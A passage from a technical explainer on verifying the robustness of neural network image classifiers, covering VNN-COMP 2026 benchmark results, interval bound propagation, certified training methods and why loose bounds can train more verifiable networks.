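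The cGAN and TLL networks are also easier to verify because they have only two to five inputs, so a verifier can split the input range instead of the neurons, as we did at x = 0 in the two-neuron example. Cutting each input's range into ten parts gives 100 small boxes for two inputs, 100,000 for five, and 10^3072 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. The parameter counts of the TLL networks are also inflated, since their weight matrices are mostly zeros.

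The ReluSplitter benchmark separates a network's size from how difficult it is to verify. It rewrites an existing network to compute exactly the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120 cases, while PyRAT decided 94.

The other, SAT ReLU, turns random 3SAT problems into networks, much as the hardness proofs do. The problems have up to 100 variables, and the networks have at most 700 hidden neurons. Four tools decided all 100 cases with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. So even networks built from an NP-complete problem can be practical to verify at this size, although random problems may not be the hardest.

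### Residual networks and transformers

The residual networks in the table better show what verifiers can do when every pixel may change. The two CIFAR-100 networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, and the larger is close to ResNet-18, a standard design. Each tool had 100 seconds per image.

The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, drew images at random but removed every one that plain CROWN could already verify, so 127 proofs out of 200 is not a certified accuracy. The team kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that claim false proofs. The TinyImageNet benchmark was filtered similarly. The counts do show that branch and bound settles most of the cases that a single pass of bounds leaves open. Vibecheck, which has its own implementation, left almost the same numbers undecided (42 and 22).

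The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN bounds, so we can't infer from these results how well a verifier would handle an ordinarily trained residual network of the same size.

Transformers are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply computed values by one another and pass them through an exponential, so splitting can't make them linear as it does a ReLU network. The α,β-CROWN team therefore kept the two vision transformers very small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler component. The networks classify only about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 cases undecided after 100 seconds each at a radius of just 1/255.

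A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, which would make it far better than α,β-CROWN on this benchmark. The result may be genuine, but the competition offers no way to tell, because it accepts a claimed proof unless some tool produces a counterexample. The benchmark's designers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. A program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. ACT's other results are also a reason for caution, since it received ten penalties on other benchmarks and decided only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, against 160 for α,β-CROWN.

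### Hard cases from certified training

In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University introduced a benchmark of six networks trained with MTL-IBP, a certified training method. Its loss is a weighted average of a loss computed from interval bounds and a loss computed from an attack. Three of the networks are standard CNN7s and three are wider versions. Even the standard CNN7 has several times as many parameters as the residual networks above.

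To find hard cases, Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table's ceiling on true robust accuracy is certified accuracy plus the share of images the verifier left undecided.

| Test set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
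| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

The verifier left only 2,994 of the 60,000 images undecided, about 5%, which is very few for networks of this size. But those images took roughly 35 days of computing time, and they can change which network looks better. At 2/255, certified accuracy is almost six points higher for the standard CNN7 than for the wide one. The wide network might still be more robust, because the upper bound on its robust accuracy is two points higher. The verifier's time limit may account for the whole difference in certified accuracy.

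The computation that complete verification requires also affects how researchers develop training methods. Kaulen and colleagues found it infeasible to run a complete verifier on every combination of training settings they tried, so they chose settings using the certified accuracy from a faster, incomplete verifier.

For the competition, Kaulen sorted the images by how long α,β-CROWN had taken. From each network he drew two images decided within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which the verifier had run out of time. That gave 60 cases, with an average time limit of six minutes.

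| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 56 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 60 |

α,β-CROWN decided 38 cases, close to the 42 it had decided during the selection, so its score mainly reflects how Kaulen picked the cases. Of the other tools, only Vibecheck decided a case that α,β-CROWN left open, by finding a counterexample. No tool decided the remaining 21.

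SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then computes CROWN bounds with adjusted slopes, without any splitting. It found as many counterexamples as the winner but produced no proofs. On these networks, a simple attack is enough for most of the refutations, but the proofs require more computationally demanding methods.

### Same sizes as in 2025, more tools

The networks haven't grown since last year. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list the same sizes for all six benchmarks in the first table, from the 138 million parameters of VGG16 down to the 68,000 of the smaller transformer. This is partly because organisers reuse benchmarks from year to year. The residual networks date from 2022 and the transformers from 2023.

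The scores can't measure the rate of progress either, because each benchmark's score is relative to that year's best tool. Ladner and colleagues list benchmarks for tracking progress between years as an idea for future competitions.

The set of competing tools has changed more. The number of ranked tools rose from seven in 2025 to thirteen in 2026, and the number running on GPUs rose from four to ten. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2026. In 2025 its developers added a technique that discards parts of a case already known to be safe. They report that it cut both problem size and running time by more than half on one family of problems, about the stability of neural controllers.

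Verifiers now handle much larger networks than they did in 2017. A CNN7 has nearly fifty times as many ReLUs as the digit network that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake verified that year, and α,β-CROWN decides 85% to 99% of the test images on the six networks above. However, the digit network and these six were all trained using bounds to make them easier to verify.

### The memory limit

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. To find the range of every neuron in a layer, CROWN carries one weighted sum backwards for each neuron, and the coefficients of these sums form a large matrix. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations must hold these matrices, along with the network's weights, on a single GPU. They tested a network with one hidden layer of 262,144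 neurons, whose weights take up about 4 GB. Computing bounds for 2,048 inputs at once needed 26.8 GB, more than the 24 GB on the largest GPU available in the competition.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin borrowed two methods from the training of large models and tried each on two GPUs. Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices between the GPUs. It halved the peak memory on the wide network, to 13.5 GB per GPU. Computing exact CROWN ranges for the neurons inside a divided block would require constant communication between the GPUs, so the method uses interval arithmetic there instead. The bounds remain sound but loosen quickly with depth. On a digit network, they were off by up to about 6 with two divided blocks and by almost 800 with three, which is too loose to prove a margin positive.

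Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights across GPUs. Each GPU assembles a layer's full weights just before using them and deletes them right after. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the bounds are bitwise identical to those computed without sharding. On wide networks, sharding cut peak memory by 34% to 39%.

Neither saving helps much with branch and bound, where the slopes α take up most of the memory. The verifier stores a separate slope for each unstable neuron in every branch it is processing. For one small digit network, the weights took up 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB when the verifier processed 4,096 branches at once. Dividing the weights saved no memory on that network, and the overhead added 4 MB. On the larger CIFAR-100 network from the competition, the slopes took up more than 4 GB of the 4.6 GB used.

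Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes themselves. That would let a verifier process more branches at a time or handle wider networks. It wouldn't reduce the number of branches required for a proof, which would still grow exponentially.

### Proofs and rounding errors

Most verification algorithms are designed for exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. If a verifier proves that a margin never falls below 0.000001, rounding in the deployed network could still make the margin slightly negative on some allowed image and produce the wrong class. The result can depend on the machine, because different hardware and software add up the same numbers in a different order. Rounding inside the verifier can also cause errors by pushing a bound that should be negative above zero. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts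 for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the property's conditions by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this in effect changes the problem. An image just outside the ball could count as a counterexample, so one tool could correctly prove a case while another refuted it with a counterexample that the rules accepted.

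The 2026 rules are stricter. The image must lie exactly within the allowed limits, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of one standard program. If the network's output violates the property there, the counterexample is valid. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the software because the reference program also rounds.

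Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests for false proofs by hiding counterexamples where attacks such as PGD are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of its 60 cases, while SuperSimple's PGD search found none. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the competition on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT received eight. The organisers also penalise tools for reporting a counterexample without supplying a valid one, so a penalty doesn't always mean a false proof.

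Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is currently no similar way to check a claimed proof, so we have to trust the verifier's code. Researchers have begun to build verifiers that write out their proofs for a separate program to check, and the organisers hope to require this eventually.

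## How does training on bounds make a network easy to verify?

The simplest way to train a network on bounds uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value. On an ordinary network of any size, these intervals are so loose that they prove almost nothing. But *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that training can produce networks on which they are nearly exact.

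### Interval bound propagation step by step

IBP describes each neuron's range by a centre μ and a radius r, so the range runs from μ − r to μ + r. For an image x and a perturbation radius ε, the steps are as follows.

1. Give every colour value its value in x as the centre and ε as the radius.
2. For a linear or convolutional layer with weights W and biases b, compute the new centres Wμ + b and the new radii |W|r, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed.
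3. For a ReLU layer, apply the ReLU to both ends of each range, then convert back to a centre and a radius.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last hidden layer.
5. Treat the margin over each rival class as one more linear layer and compute its range. The lower end, μ − r, is a lower bound on that margin.

The minus signs disappear in step 2 because IBP assumes every input to a neuron can move to the worst end of its range independently of the others. In the two-neuron network from earlier, the outputs h₁ and h₂ each have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The margin, 0.25 + h₁ − h₂, has centre 0.25 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so its lower bound is −0.75, as before.

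Step 5 subtracts the two scores before bounding them, which gives a tighter bound than bounding each score separately. Suppose a hidden neuron h ranges from 0 to 1, the correct class scores 2h and the rival scores h. Bounding the scores separately gives a worst-case margin of 0 − 1 = −1, but the actual margin is 2h − h = h, which can't be negative. With one choice of loss, this step raised median certified accuracy by about four points for a small digit network and by 0.3 points for a large one.

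The lower bounds on the margins then replace the true margins in the cross-entropy loss. Gowal and colleagues mix this certified loss with the ordinary one:

training loss = κ × (loss on the unperturbed image) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the lower bounds).

The bounds are simple functions of the weights, so gradient descent can improve them. They are also quick to compute, taking about as long as two ordinary passes through the network, because step 2 needs two matrix multiplications where an ordinary pass needs one. On a small digit network, one epoch (a pass over all the training images) took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training that used seven PGD steps.

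### The same function with different weights

Training on these bounds doesn't improve the verifier. It finds weights for which a weak verifier is good enough.

The two-neuron network shows that networks computing the same function can differ in how easy they are to verify. Its output weights are 1 for h₁ and −1 for h₂, and because h₁ and h₂ are always equal, the two terms cancel. Setting both output weights to zero therefore leaves the function unchanged, with a constant margin of 0.25. But the radius in step 5 is now zero, so the interval bound is 0.25, and the verifier that failed on the old weights can complete the proof without splitting.

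Gradient descent on the interval bound moves the network in a similar direction. If the output weight for h₂ is −a, where a is positive, the bound is 0.25 − a, so each step that shrinks a raises the bound. When a reaches zero, the margin is 0.25 + h₁. This function differs from the original, but it is also never below 0.25, and interval arithmetic proves this immediately.

The same effect appears in real image classifiers. Gowal and colleagues checked their IBP-trained networks with intervals alone and with a mixed-integer solver that had up to ten minutes per image. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, intervals proved 31.6% of the images robust and the solver proved 32.0%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the figures were 91.8% and 92.0%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 44.1% for intervals and 50.0% for the solver. For adversarially trained networks of the same sizes, the solver could not establish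 any useful certified accuracy within the time limit.

### Why training has to start gently

At the start of training, the interval bounds are so wide that minimising the certified loss directly fails. Gowal and colleagues therefore introduced this loss gradually. On CIFAR-10, they used ordinary training for the first 5,000 of 100,000 steps. Over the next 50,000 steps, ε rose steadily from zero to 1.1 times the radius used for testing, while κ fell from 1 to either 0.5 or 0, whichever gave the better result.

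Without the gradual rise in ε, no digit network learned at radius 0.4. The best reached 11.35% accuracy, which is exactly the share of ones among the MNIST test digits, so it probably classified every image as a one.

Shi and colleagues explained in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* why the initial bounds are wide. Ordinary initialisation assumes that the positive and negative terms in a neuron's weighted sum largely cancel, so that with n inputs and random weights the sum grows only with √n. The radius of the neuron's range, which is half its width, grows with n because it is a sum of absolute values, which cannot cancel. On average, a linear layer multiplies the width of the ranges by n times the average absolute weight, and the ReLU then halves it.

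With a widely used initialisation, the combined factor is √n/4. The largest layer of CNN7 has 32,768 inputs per neuron, so its factor is about 45. Multiplying the factors for all six hidden layers gives a total factor of more than 100,000. To keep the factor at 1, the average absolute weight must be 2/n. For normally distributed weights, this requires a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which Shi and colleagues call IBP initialisation.

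They also added batch normalisation after every layer to rescale its values to a stable average and spread. While ε was rising, they added two penalties to the loss. One applies when a layer's average range is more than twice as wide as the input's. The other discourages the network from relying too heavily on neurons that are always off, or on neurons that are always on.

With these changes, training took 160 epochs, compared with 2,000 to 3,200 in earlier work. By their estimate, it took 2.6 hours on one GPU, while the older IBP schedule took about 11 hours on four. Average certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured with intervals, was 34.4%, compared with 31.6% for the original method.

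Most of that improvement came from batch normalisation, which raised certified accuracy from 30.6% to 33.0% with the same short schedule. Adding the new initialisation alone lowered it slightly, to 32.4%, and the initialisation helped only when combined with the penalties. Batch normalisation already rescales the layers, which weakens the effect of the initial weights.

### Measuring how tight the bounds are

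A network can have narrow interval bounds simply because all its outputs are small, so the width alone doesn't show how accurate the bounds are. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures accuracy by propagation tightness, which is the width of the smallest box that contains all the network's outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that its box is far too wide.

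Both widths are easy to calculate in a two-layer network without ReLUs. If the layers have weights W₁ and W₂, the smallest box has radius |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so terms that would have cancelled add up instead.

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, both with first-layer weight 1. If the output weights are 1 and −0.5, the network computes x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the smallest box has radius 0.5ε. IBP computes a radius of (1 + 0.5)ε = 1.5ε, so the tightness is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. If the output weights are 1 and 0.5, the network computes 1.5x and both radii are 1.5ε, so the tightness is 1.

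More generally, in a two-layer linear network, each path from an input to an output through a hidden neuron contributes the product of its two weights. IBP is exact when, for every pair of input and output, no two of these products have opposite signs.

Random weights rarely meet this condition. For a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden neurons, Mao and colleagues calculated a tightness of about 0.056 at initialisation, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. They proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, lowering the extra loss caused by ε can't reduce a linear network's tightness.

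The smallest box is hard to compute for a ReLU network, so Mao and colleagues estimated tightness from a tiny neighbourhood of each image, where no neuron switches on or off and the network is linear. For a small network that classifies digits, the estimate was within 0.5% of the exact value for radii up to 0.05, and within 2.2% at radius 0.1. The table gives their results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

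| Training | Radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

After adversarial training at radius 2/255, the IBP box is about a thousand times too wide. After IBP training, it is about 25% too wide at 2/255 and about 2% too wide at 8/255. This difference fits the results of Gowal and colleagues, whose solver added much more to the interval proofs at 2/255 than at 8/255. In a separate experiment over a wide range of radii, adversarial training barely changed the tightness, while IBP training raised it to 0.98.

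*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that IBP training very probably reaches a state where intervals certify every training image, provided the network is a wide enough two-layer ReLU network and the radius is small enough. But the radius the theorem allows shrinks with the cube of the number of training images, so the theorem doesn't explain why IBP training succeeds at the radii used on CIFAR-10.

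### Fewer active and fewer unstable neurons

Training on bounds also tends to switch neurons off, because this is an easy way to tighten the bounds. A neuron that is off for every image in the ball always outputs zero, so it adds nothing to the width of the next layer's ranges.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shi and colleagues found that 91% of the neurons in a CNN7 without batch normalisation were always off and 7% were always on. With batch normalisation, the shares were 76% and 21%, and certified accuracy was four points higher. Interval bounds left only 2% to 3% of the neurons unstable in both networks. Although that is roughly 5,000 to 6,000 neurons, they add little to the width of the bounds, which are often positive before any splitting.

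Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, tested networks trained with six certified methods and two adversarial ones. They sampled 50 perturbed versions of each image and counted the neurons that switched on or off. Sampling can miss a switch, but for the certified networks the counts were close to the upper limits from IBP.

Adversarial and certified training both left far fewer unstable neurons than ordinary training did. The solving times discussed earlier suggested that adversarial training also stabilises neurons, and these counts are more direct evidence. Certified training left even fewer unstable neurons than adversarial training. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as a network trained with EDAC, a strong adversarial method.

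With fewer switches, the network's function has fewer linear pieces and its loss surface is less fragmented. This helps attacks as well as branch and bound, because a gradient stays informative over a larger part of the ball. Mao, Balauca and Vechev note that in certified training methods that include an attack, a single-step attack works about as well as a stronger one.

It is less clear whether switching off so many neurons is harmful. Shi and colleagues argue that dead neurons waste capacity, and their batch normalisation results fit that view. In *CTBENCH*, an ordinary digit network used 43% of its neurons on an unperturbed image, and certified networks used fewer. But at radius 0.1, two newer certified methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, were more accurate than IBP while using fewer neurons. At radius 0.3 they used more neurons than IBP. So the number of active neurons alone doesn't determine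 accuracy, and the best number seems to depend on the radius.

### Training neurons to be stable

Training can also directly penalise the unstable neurons that make branch and bound slow. An early method, ReLU stability training (2018), computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and pushes both to the same side of zero.

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, presented by Liu, Zhao and colleagues in 2025, describes a newer method that doesn't use bounds. The method compares the inputs to the neurons in each hidden layer on the original image with those on a perturbed image. It combines the layers' similarities into a score, giving more weight to layers with fewer neurons, and subtracts a penalty if the final outputs differ. An attack similar to PGD searches the ball for the image with the lowest score. The training loss then rewards a high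 score on that image, along with correct classification of the original.

Liu and colleagues trained networks to classify digits at radius 0.3 and ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds each. On a network with about 170,000 parameters, checked at radius 0.2, verification took an average of 39.1 seconds after ReLU stability training and 8.7 seconds after consistency training. This speed-up of about 4.5 times matches the largest they report.

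The table shows the share of images proved robust on a larger network, with 1.9 million parameters. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial (PGD) | 99.3% | 87.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| adversarial (TRADES) | 99.1% | 94.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| ReLU stability | 99.3% | 86.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| neuron consistency | 99.0% | 96.6% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
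| stability and consistency | 98.8% | 96.6% | 88.5% | 38.9% |

At radius 0.2, consistency training made proofs possible on nearly half of the images with almost no loss of accuracy. At radius 0.3, it left 52.5% of the neurons stable, compared with practically none for the other single methods, but α,β-CROWN still proved nothing within the limit because too many neurons remained unstable for its search. At the same radius, Gowal and colleagues proved an IBP-trained network robust on 92% of the images. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the networks differ, but it suggests that stabilising neurons on sampled images can't replace penalising wide bounds.

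Combining consistency training with ReLU stability training, which does use bounds, worked much better than either method alone. On CIFAR-10, consistency training had a clearer trade-off with accuracy, and Liu and colleagues had to tune each method to similar accuracies to compare them fairly.

In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues instead target the loss of cancellation. If all the weights in each layer have the same sign, no terms can cancel and intervals lose much less precision. They added a penalty on negative weights to the training loss. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a mild penalty made verification much easier and only slightly reduced accuracy and robustness. Beyond a certain strength, the reduction in accuracy and robustness outweighed the gain in ease of verification.

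### What the penalty costs in accuracy

Making intervals tight restricts what a network can compute. Mao and colleagues quantified this restriction for two-layer linear networks with no zero weights. If IBP is exact, then for any two inputs and any two outputs, the signs of three of the four input-output effects determine the sign of the fourth. So in a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs are independent.

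For example, suppose one output should rise with both inputs, while another should rise with the first input and fall with the second. No such network can compute both outputs with exact intervals. A network with some zero weights can, because each hidden neuron can then carry just one of the inputs. This may partly explain why Gowal and colleagues found extremely sparse filters in the first layers of their robust networks. But a hidden neuron that responds to few inputs, or affects few outputs, contributes less to what the network can compute. Gowal and colleagues concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity.

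Training on bounds lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, slightly for digits and much more for photographs. In *CTBENCH*, a CNN7 trained with IBP for radius 0.3 classified 98.5% of unperturbed MNIST digits correctly, one percentage point less than after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 91.3%, while IBP reached 67.5% for radius 2/255 and 48.5% for 8/255.

Adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy, so tight bounds don't account for all of this loss. At 2/255, adversarial training reached 88.7%, less than three points below ordinary training. The remaining 21 points of the loss come from training on interval bounds.

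This drawback is partly avoidable. Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared tightness with certified accuracy across the six certified methods, using a complete verifier that can make up for some looseness in the bounds. At the smaller radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to zero. At the larger radii the pattern was less clear, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

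## Why do loose bounds train better networks than tight ones?

Networks trained on tighter bounds often end up with lower certified accuracy than networks trained on looser ones, which researchers call the paradox of certified training. Intervals are the loosest bounds in common use for training. Linear bounds such as CROWN's are usually much closer to the true worst-case loss, so training on them should less often penalise a network for errors that no allowed perturbation can cause.

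In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues compared five relaxations on one small convolutional network for MNIST digits. They measured each relaxation's tightness by using it to certify an ordinarily trained network at many radii and taking the area under the curve of certified accuracy. They then trained a new network with each relaxation and certified it with the same one.

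| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy, radius 0.1 | Certified accuracy, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 94.6% | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 92.7% | 83.7% |
| intervals inside, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 93.4% | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 94.9% | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 94.5% | 70.2% |

hBox tracks linear layers and stable neurons exactly but replaces each unstable neuron with an interval. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines.

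At radius 0.3, the two tightest relaxations scored about 17 points below intervals. At radius 0.1, all five relaxations were within 2.3 points of each other, and on a fully connected network DeepZ scored 92.5% against 89.5% for intervals. Loose bounds therefore train better networks mainly at large radii.

A relaxation that is tighter on ordinary networks can be looser on others. On the interval-trained network at radius 0.3, intervals proved 86.8% of the images robust, while CROWN and DeepZ each proved fewer than half. Each kind of training produces networks that suit its own bounds, so the choice of verifier could distort a comparison of training methods. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by checking every network with the complete verifier MN-BaB. On a smaller digit network at radius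 0.3, interval training still did better, with 77.2% of images proved robust against 66.7% for CROWN training.

### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues argue that tight bounds fail because they are hard to optimise. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, so on any given weights it proves robustness for every image that intervals do. The best weights for intervals are therefore at least as good under hBox, so a perfect optimiser could never do worse with hBox. In the experiment, hBox training ended three points lower than interval training, which suggests that gradient descent missed better weights. This argument doesn't extend to CROWN, which isn't strictly tighter than intervals.

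"On the Paradox of Certified Training" identifies two properties of a relaxation that affect optimisation. A relaxation is continuous if its bounds never jump when the weights change slightly. Its sensitivity is how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights.

A network with a single ReLU shows how a jump arises. Its output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the parameter we train. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1, because the neuron is off at x = −1. Interval bounds give exactly this value.

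CROWN's standard rule gives the line below an unstable ReLU a slope of 1 if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below, and a slope of 0 otherwise. The range here runs from w − 1 to w + 1, so the slope depends on the sign of w:

- If w is zero or negative, the slope is 0 and the bound is 0 + 1 = 1.
- If w is positive, the slope is 1 and the bound is the minimum of x + w + 1, which is w.

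Raising w from −0.01 to 0.01 makes the bound fall from 1 to 0.01, although the true minimum doesn't change. The bound is flat just before the jump, so its gradient can't be used to predict the jump. In a large network, any unstable neuron can cause such a jump. hBox also has jumps where a neuron becomes stable and an exact expression replaces its interval.

For a neuron whose input ranges from l to u, DeepZ uses the slope u/(u − l), which avoids jumps because it changes gradually with the weights. But both u and u − l depend on the weights, and later layers combine many such ratios. To measure the effect, Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient and wrote the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ. They defined sensitivity as the highest degree these polynomials can have.

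For intervals and hBox the degree is 1, so the bounds consist of straight pieces. For DeepZ and CROWN, the formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. This limit is a worst case, and the actual loss surface may be much simpler. Of the five relaxations, only intervals have neither jumps nor high sensitivity.

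An experiment with loosened intervals gives more direct evidence about jumps. One version widened every neuron's range by 2 on each side before each ReLU, and training on it reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3. Other versions varied the widening between 0 and 2 in a sawtooth pattern, which made the bounds tighter but added jumps. Among these, certified accuracy was 78.3% with the fewest jumps, 68.0% with a hundred times as many, and 11.3% with a thousand times as many, which is what a constant answer would score. A finer sawtooth is also steeper between its jumps, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the jumps completely, but it does show that training with a tighter bound can produce a much worse network.

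Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but none of their modified versions outperformed interval bounds. For example, fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1 removed the switch between slopes but created new jumps at the points where a neuron becomes inactive for every allowed input.

### Pressure towards simple weights

The other explanation is that loose bounds keep the loss high until the weights make the network easy to verify. Mao and colleagues found that interval training greatly raises propagation tightness, which measures how exact the interval bounds are, while training without intervals barely raises it.

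In the earlier two-neuron network, with margin 0.25 + h₁ − a·h₂, training on the interval bound pushes a towards zero. The exact minimum is 0.25 for every a from 0 to 1, so a loss based on it would not push a in either direction.

The two explanations are largely compatible, since one covers why gradient descent works poorly with tight bounds and the other covers what interval training does to the network. But they lead to different predictions if the tight loss became easy to optimise. If optimisation were the only obstacle, tight bounds should then train better networks than loose ones at every radius. If large radii also require pressure towards easily verified weights, tight bounds should do better at small radii but still do worse at large ones.

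### CROWN-IBP, an early compromise

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, combined the two kinds of bound in a method called CROWN-IBP. It computes the ranges of all hidden neurons with intervals, then makes a single backward pass with CROWN to bound the margins. Training uses the mixture

β × (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) × (interval bound),

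where β usually falls from 1 to 0 while the perturbation radius rises. Both parts are valid lower bounds on the margin, so the mixture is too. The linear bound stabilises the early phase, when intervals are extremely loose, and training ends on intervals alone.

CROWN-IBP also avoids most of CROWN's computation. Full CROWN makes a backward pass for every hidden neuron, so for a network with L layers of n neurons, it takes roughly L·n times as long as an ordinary pass. CROWN-IBP needs backward passes only for the outputs, so the factor is roughly the number of classes, which is ten on CIFAR-10.

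In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP raised the best certified accuracy from 29.2% with pure intervals to 33.1% at radius 8/255, and from 44.8% to 54.0% at 2/255. At 2/255, however, they kept β at 1 throughout, so training never moved to pure intervals. Standard accuracy improved at both radii.

Switching to intervals matters at large radii. On the digit network in the table, training that kept the linear output bound throughout reached 75.4%, while Jovanović and colleagues got 86.6% with the full CROWN-IBP schedule, almost the same as with intervals. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 in 2026, they also found that β should end high at a radius of 2/255 and close to zero at 8/255.

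Zhang and colleagues instead conjectured that the paradox arises because linear relaxations restrict the network too strongly at large radii. In a small digit network trained with an older linear relaxation, the weights in one layer grew until the radius reached about 0.2, then shrank as certified accuracy fell. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. This evidence comes from one layer of one network, and the smaller weights could be a result of poor optimisation as well as a cause of poor accuracy.

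### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues tested the optimisation explanation by smoothing the loss. Their method, Gaussian loss smoothing, replaces the loss at weights θ with its average over random nearby weights:

smoothed loss(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where every entry of e is normal noise with standard deviation σ.

They proved that the smoothed loss has no jumps and is differentiable everywhere, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast. In the one-ReLU example, smoothing turns the sudden fall at w = 0 into a steep slope that gradient descent can use. Too little noise leaves the jumps almost intact, while too much flattens the useful structure.

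The average can't be computed exactly, so they estimated its gradient in two ways. The first, PGPE, compares the loss after adding random noise to the weights with the loss after subtracting the same noise from the original weights. It repeats this for 128 random directions to estimate which way the loss falls. The method needs no derivatives, but 128 directions cover only a small part of the weight space, even for a network with 5,200 to 6,800 weights. The table shows certified accuracy on networks of that size.

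| Test set and radius | Intervals, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | Intervals, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
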